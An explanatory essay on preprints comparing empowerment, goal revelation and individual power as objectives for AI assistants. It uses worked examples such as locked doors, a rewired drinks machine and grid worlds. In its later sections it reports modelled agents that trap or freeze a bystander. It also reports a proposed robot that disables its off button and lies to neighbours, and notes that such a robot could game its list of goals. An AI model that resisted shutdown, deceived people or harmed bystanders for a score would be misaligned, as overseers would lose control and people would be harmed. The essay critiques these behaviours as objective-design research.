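Cannell and his critics disagreed about whether people always want more options. Channel capacity counts even options that nobody has a use for, like the thousand settings of the unconnected dial. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, a preprint by Jaime Ruiz-Serra, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Jobst Heitzig, shows with a small example how badly this can mislead an assistant.

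A person stands in a hub with four rooms around it and wants to enter one of them. The hub also has a board of seven on-off switches, which do nothing she cares about. She has three steps, and in each she can try a door, flip a switch or wait. A robot can either lock the doors and let her flip the switches, or unlock the doors and freeze the switches.

If the switches work, she can do eight distinguishable things at each step: flip one of the seven switches, or wait. (Trying a locked door has the same effect as waiting.) Each series of three choices produces a different history, so there are 8³ = 512 histories, and her empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. If the doors work, she can wait throughout, or enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, after which she stays there. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes her empowerment therefore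 locks the doors, which prevents her from reaching any of her goals.

Counting final states instead of whole histories leads to the same conclusion. In three steps she can turn on any set of up to three switches, so there are 64 possible final boards, or 6 bits. With the doors open she can end in five places, or 2.32 bits. Adding more switches widens the gap without limit.

The example depends on the robot having to choose. If a robot that maximized her empowerment could turn on the switches and open the doors, it would do both, and she would have 804 possible histories, or 9.65 bits. But real assistants have limited time, so they often do have to choose.

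### Tea and coffee

One possible fix is to measure how far events depend on what the person wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this goal revelation, and define it as the mutual information between a person's goal and the history that follows, or how much an observer would learn about her goal by watching. With the switches on and the doors locked, goal revelation is zero, because nothing happens whichever door she tries. With the doors open it is 2 bits, because the room she enters shows which of the four she wanted, so a robot maximizing goal revelation would open the doors.

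Goal revelation fails in another way. Suppose a drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee. It delivers the right drink 90% of the time and otherwise nothing, and its user is equally likely to want either. An observer who sees a drink learns which one she wanted, and an observer who sees an empty cup learns nothing about it, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires, pressing the button for tea gives her coffee or nothing, and she never gets the drink she wants. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the wiring can still work out what she wanted whenever a drink comes out.

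Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of equally likely goals. If the results are swapped among the goals, so that each goal produces another's result, the mutual information stays the same, because it depends only on how well the results distinguish the goals. The proof assumes that the person keeps acting as before, but a real user would learn to press the other button after a cup or two. The problem is more serious when results take a long time to appear, as with a choice between two pension plans.

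Reddy, Levine and Dragan had already met this problem in practice. They pointed out in 2022 that randomly shuffling an interface's keys doesn't change the mutual information between a user's commands and the next state. They expected people to give less consistent commands through an unintuitive interface, so they added a term that rewards consistency.

### From goals within reach to bits of influence

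Individual power avoids both failures because it depends on whether people get what they are trying to get. For each goal g on a list of candidates, let C(g) be the probability that the person would reach it if she pursued it. Then

individual power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over the whole list and ζ, which is at least 1, sets how much reliability matters. Someone who can reach any of four goals with certainty has 2 bits. Someone with a 50% chance of reaching each has 1 bit if ζ is 1, and none if ζ is 2. With the locked doors or the swapped wires, every C(g) is zero and individual power falls to minus infinity. Unlike POWER, the measure doesn't assume an optimal agent, because C(g) comes from a model of how this person would actually behave.

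The main theorem in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge* puts the measures in order:

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence exercised ≤ empowerment

The floor is a number of bits calculated from individual power. Individual power can't come first in the chain itself because it can be larger than empowerment.

To see where the floor comes from, imagine an observer who watches what happens and guesses that the person wanted whatever she got. If she usually gets what she wants, and no history satisfies two goals at once, the observer will usually be right, so the history must carry a good deal of information about her goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns the observer's error rate into bits. With N equally likely goals and an error rate of at most e,

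floor = log₂ N − H(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

where H(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. For the correctly wired drinks machine, N is 2 and e is 0.1, so the floor is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

The second inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through what the person does, so the history can't reveal more about her goal than her actions put into it. The measure of what they put in is directed information, which leaves out anything that she merely observes. The last inequality holds because her actual behaviour is one of the ways of choosing actions, and empowerment takes the best of them all. For the examples so far, in bits:

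| Situation | Floor | Goal revelation | Influence exercised | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches work, doors locked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Doors work, switches frozen | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.70 |
| Drinks machine, correct wiring | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Drinks machine, swapped wiring | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An assistant that gives a person high individual power therefore also guarantees her some goal revelation and some empowerment. Neither of these guarantees high individual power, since the first row has high empowerment without goal revelation, and the last has goal revelation without any success. A sharp fall in empowerment is still a warning sign whatever she wants, because someone with very little empowerment can't have much individual power over a list of incompatible goals.

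Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments to find out how often the measures disagree outside examples designed to make them disagree. Each environment had 50 states, and in each state a person had eight actions that led by chance to five outcomes, all of them goals. The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 57.8% of environments. The state with the most goal revelation had the highest floor in 41.8%.

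They compare the first figure to a coin flip, which makes the agreement sound worse than it is, because two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time. When the measures favoured different states, the difference tended to be small. The state with the most goal revelation ranked, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment. Agreement was weaker with more actions and outcomes. They acknowledge that the simulation favours agreement, because it contains no useless switches or swapped wires. It suggests that empowerment is a fair guide when everything people can control matters to them, and the first example shows what happens when some of it doesn't.

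They also derive a lower bound on goal revelation that a company could calculate from records of how people use its product, by comparing how often users get what they want with how often they would by chance. With four incompatible goals, a 90% success rate against 25% by chance implies at least 1.37 bits of goal revelation. They recommend the bound for monitoring but not for training, because rewarding a system for its own measurement gives it an incentive to corrupt that measurement. To calculate the bound, the company would first need to know what each user wanted, and the success rate would then be a more direct measure of how well it serves them.

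According to the preprint's statement on AI use, Anthropic's Claude drafted the text, did the mathematical derivations and wrote the code. One researcher directed the work and revised the prose, Google's Gemini and other instances of Claude checked for mistakes, and all three researchers take responsibility for the result. Readers can check the examples by hand, and the chain combines inequalities known to information theorists for decades. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the three measures would be a safe objective by itself.

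### The person in the hallway

So far the assistant has had only one person to consider. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) added a bystander in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, the first version of a study later renamed *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. Their grid worlds contain a simulated user, whom the assistant is supposed to help, and a simulated bystander with her own goals. The two don't compete, because each receives a separate reward for reaching a star and they can stand on it together.

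Yang and colleagues first trained the two people to reach their goals while the assistant moved at random. They then fixed the people's behaviour and trained the assistant, which couldn't see anyone's goal, to maximize one of four quantities for the user: an estimate of empowerment, Du and colleagues' variance proxy, Franzmeyer and colleagues' discrete choice, or their entropic choice. They estimated empowerment on the assumption that the user acted at random.

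They tried four kinds of assistant, each in a grid designed for it. One could push and pull boxes next to it, and another could only push them. The third had no body and could move any box. The fourth could do the same and also freeze the bystander for four steps. In all four grids and with all four objectives, the bystander lost empowerment as the assistant learned to increase the user's.

In the first grid, the user starts in a corner behind the assistant and some boxes. The assistant learned to push a box into a narrow hallway, which let the user out and shut the bystander in. Stepping aside and leaving the box alone would have helped the user just as much. But the objective gave no weight to the bystander, so it didn't favor the harmless solution, and the assistant never pulled the box back. In the fourth grid, the assistant froze the bystander more and more often as training went on.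 People in these grids can't walk through each other, so a frozen bystander may be easier for the user to get around, and the bystander's effect on the user's movements is easier to predict.

Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first grid by moving the key and the stars. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them, or 96%. In the other four, the star was in the hallway and the assistant couldn't block it. All the versions had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, and any loss counted, however small, so the 96% is not an estimate of how common the problem is. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the revised study reports that an assistant that maximizes one person's empowerment reduces a bystander's in 27% to 56% of procedurally generated environments. Yang and colleagues say that the problem occurs only where there is a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one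 person can pass through at a time. Homes and hospitals, where they expect such assistants to work, have many bottlenecks.

Limiting the assistant's abilities did not solve the problem. The assistant that could only push boxes helped the user less than the one that could also pull them, but harmed the bystander about as much. Having the assistant maximize the sum of the two people's empowerment worked better. In the 106 versions where the bystander had been harmed, she now gained empowerment in about half (52% according to the main text, 48% according to the appendix), and her empowerment did not change significantly in the rest. The user earned less reward than when the assistant served the user alone. In the original grid, though, both people did better than with an assistant that acted at random.

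Yang and colleagues see the user's loss as a serious drawback because the assistant's job is to help the user. Whether it is a drawback depends on what the user was entitled to, and a user who does best when a stranger is shut in a hallway has a weak claim to that outcome. The sum also has a more general weakness, because it allows any trade that increases the total. If a user has 5 bits and a bystander has 1, the assistant can take away the bystander's last bit to give the user two more.

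### An objective with a bias toward the powerless

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, by Heitzig and Ram Potham, proposes an objective that would rule out this trade. They start from requirements that a measure of human power should meet and work out which formulas meet them. For example, individual power should not change when someone adds an unreachable goal to the list, and it should be higher for a person who can choose between two certain outcomes than for one who can choose between two coin tosses. Power over two unrelated matters should add up. These and a few more technical requirements lead to the formula for individual power, with ζ above 1, and they suggest a value of 2. Their C(g) also gives a goal less weight the longer it takes to reach, and they chose its exact form for simplicity.

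To combine the power of several people, they require that everyone count the same and that a transfer from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raise the total, as long as it doesn't reverse their positions. They also require that adding an all-powerful person change nothing. The result is

aggregate power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where I is each person's individual power, the sum runs over everyone, and ξ sets how strongly the formula favours the weak. A person with little power contributes a large term to the sum and so pulls the total down. With ξ at 1, the trade between user and bystander looks like this:

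| User's bits | Bystander's bits | Simple sum | Aggregate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 0.91 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.00 |

Heitzig and Potham also prove how far the formula protects a person's last bit. If everyone has 1 bit, no gain to k others can make up for reducing one person to zero, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. When ξ is 1, this protection holds against gains to only one other person, so the robot should accept the trade if two others each rise from 1 bit to more than 2. Protecting one person's last bit against gains to everyone else on Earth would require a ξ of about 33, and the robot would then ignore almost everyone except the least powerful. Heitzig and Potham admit that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to the idea of minimal individual rights.

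They treat time in a similar way. If P is the aggregate power at a given moment, the long-term objective is

L = −log₂ ⟨(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP))^ρ⟩

where the sum runs over future moments, the angle brackets mean an average over possible futures, γ discounts later moments, and η and ρ are positive numbers that penalize uneven and uncertain power. With η and ρ at 1 and no discount, two periods with 2 bits each give a long-term score of 1. A period with 4 bits followed by one with none gives −0.09. A robot with this objective would therefore not take people's power away now on the promise of giving them more later, unless the discount or the promised gain outweighed the loss.

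The robot chooses higher-scoring actions more often, to a degree that the designer sets, but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one, because Heitzig and Potham expect their formula to miss some aspects of power, and maximizing the score could damage those. A designer could also use the score only as a limit, so that the robot helped its user in ordinary ways but never let long-term human power decline. The formula would then have to meet a lower standard, since it would no longer define the robot's goal.

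### What such a robot would do

Heitzig and Potham work out the robot's behaviour in several small models. In one, it decides how many options to offer a person who picks the wrong one more often when the menu is longer. Suppose she picks the option she wants from a menu of k with probability 20/(20 + k − 1). With ζ at 2, her individual power is 1.8 bits with 5 options, 2.4 with 19, and 1.5 with 100. The robot would offer about 19, whereas one that maximized her empowerment would make the menu as long as it could.

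The robot would also ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of her goal by 1%, her score for either of two goals is 0.89 when the robot obeys at once. The score rises to 0.96 if the robot asks her to confirm once, but a second request lowers it slightly because of the extra delay. The paper also shows that the robot would make binding commitments about its future behaviour, because these help people plan. A further prediction, made without formal proof, is that it would follow social norms and divide resources fairly equally.

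Its response to being switched off is more troubling. In their model, a person can pause the robot or destroy it, and the robot can disable either button. It usually disables the one that destroys it, because people would lose its help forever. It leaves the pause button on only if people rarely press it or don't depend on it much. In their numerical example, where the robot's help is worth 10 bits, the limit on how often people can press it is about one step in 11.

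That limit is probably far too high. Heitzig and Potham's proof raises the person's power in bits to a negative exponent, whereas the objective they derive raises 2 to minus that power. With the derived objective, and ξ and η at 1, the robot would keep the pause button only if it expected people to pause it in fewer than about one step in 1,000. Under either calculation, the more useful the robot is, the less pausing it would accept. Heitzig and Potham list being open to correction among the benefits of their approach, but this robot would accept correction only when it estimated that people would lose little power. They suggest making it assume a small chance that it will break down or become corrupted. That would give it a reason to keep people from depending on it, and perhaps to leave the off switch alone.

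Heitzig and Potham acknowledge other side effects. The robot might gain more power than it gives people, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. It might also mislead people about each other. Suppose two neighbours would each keep a shared path clear only if the other did. If the robot falsely told each that the other had already agreed, both might reach more of their goals. Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty for such false beliefs. But they say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase human power as the objective measures it. This defence is weak because the measure itself may be wrong.

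### Who writes the list of goals?

Every number in this approach depends on a model of how people behave and a list of goals they might have, both of which the robot has to be given. The robot doesn't need to know which goal a person has, but it has to predict what she would do if she had each one. If the model overestimates how well she copes with long menus, the robot will offer her menus that are too long and record that her power has increased. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce models and lists that are convenient but inaccurate, a kind of wishful thinking.

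The list of goals matters just as much. In the locked-door example, individual power gave the right answer because the list contained four rooms and no switch patterns. If the list also includes every pattern, the person can reach 64 goals when the switches work, but only five when the doors work (the four rooms and the pattern already on the board). The robot would then lock the doors again, because the person's power would be 6 bits with working switches and 2.32 bits with working doors.

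Heitzig and Potham suggest an alternative that avoids having to choose a list of goals by treating every possible continuation of events as a goal. In the same example, without a discount, it gives about 9.2 bits for the switches and 4 for the doors. The useless board again scores higher, because the measure includes no judgment about which goals matter.

A robot that could influence the list of goals could raise its score without helping anyone. Adding a thousand goals that are met whatever happens, such as that the person exists or that the year has a number, would give everyone at least 10 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a robot that maximizes individual power can game the choice of its goals this way, and leave a fix to a companion paper. Preventing the robot from influencing the list or the model of human behaviour would help, but people would still have to write a good list.

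Even a good list gives all its goals equal weight. The woman in the earlier example could spend a year with her dying father or take a well-paid post abroad. If the list contains that year and each amount she might later spend, she can reach 12 goals if she stays and 71 if she goes. The robot would favour the post, as it did when it maximized her empowerment. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and updating the weights as the robot learns about her. That could give the year with her father the weight it deserves. But the robot would then have to infer what people want, and could again open door B for someone on her way to door C.
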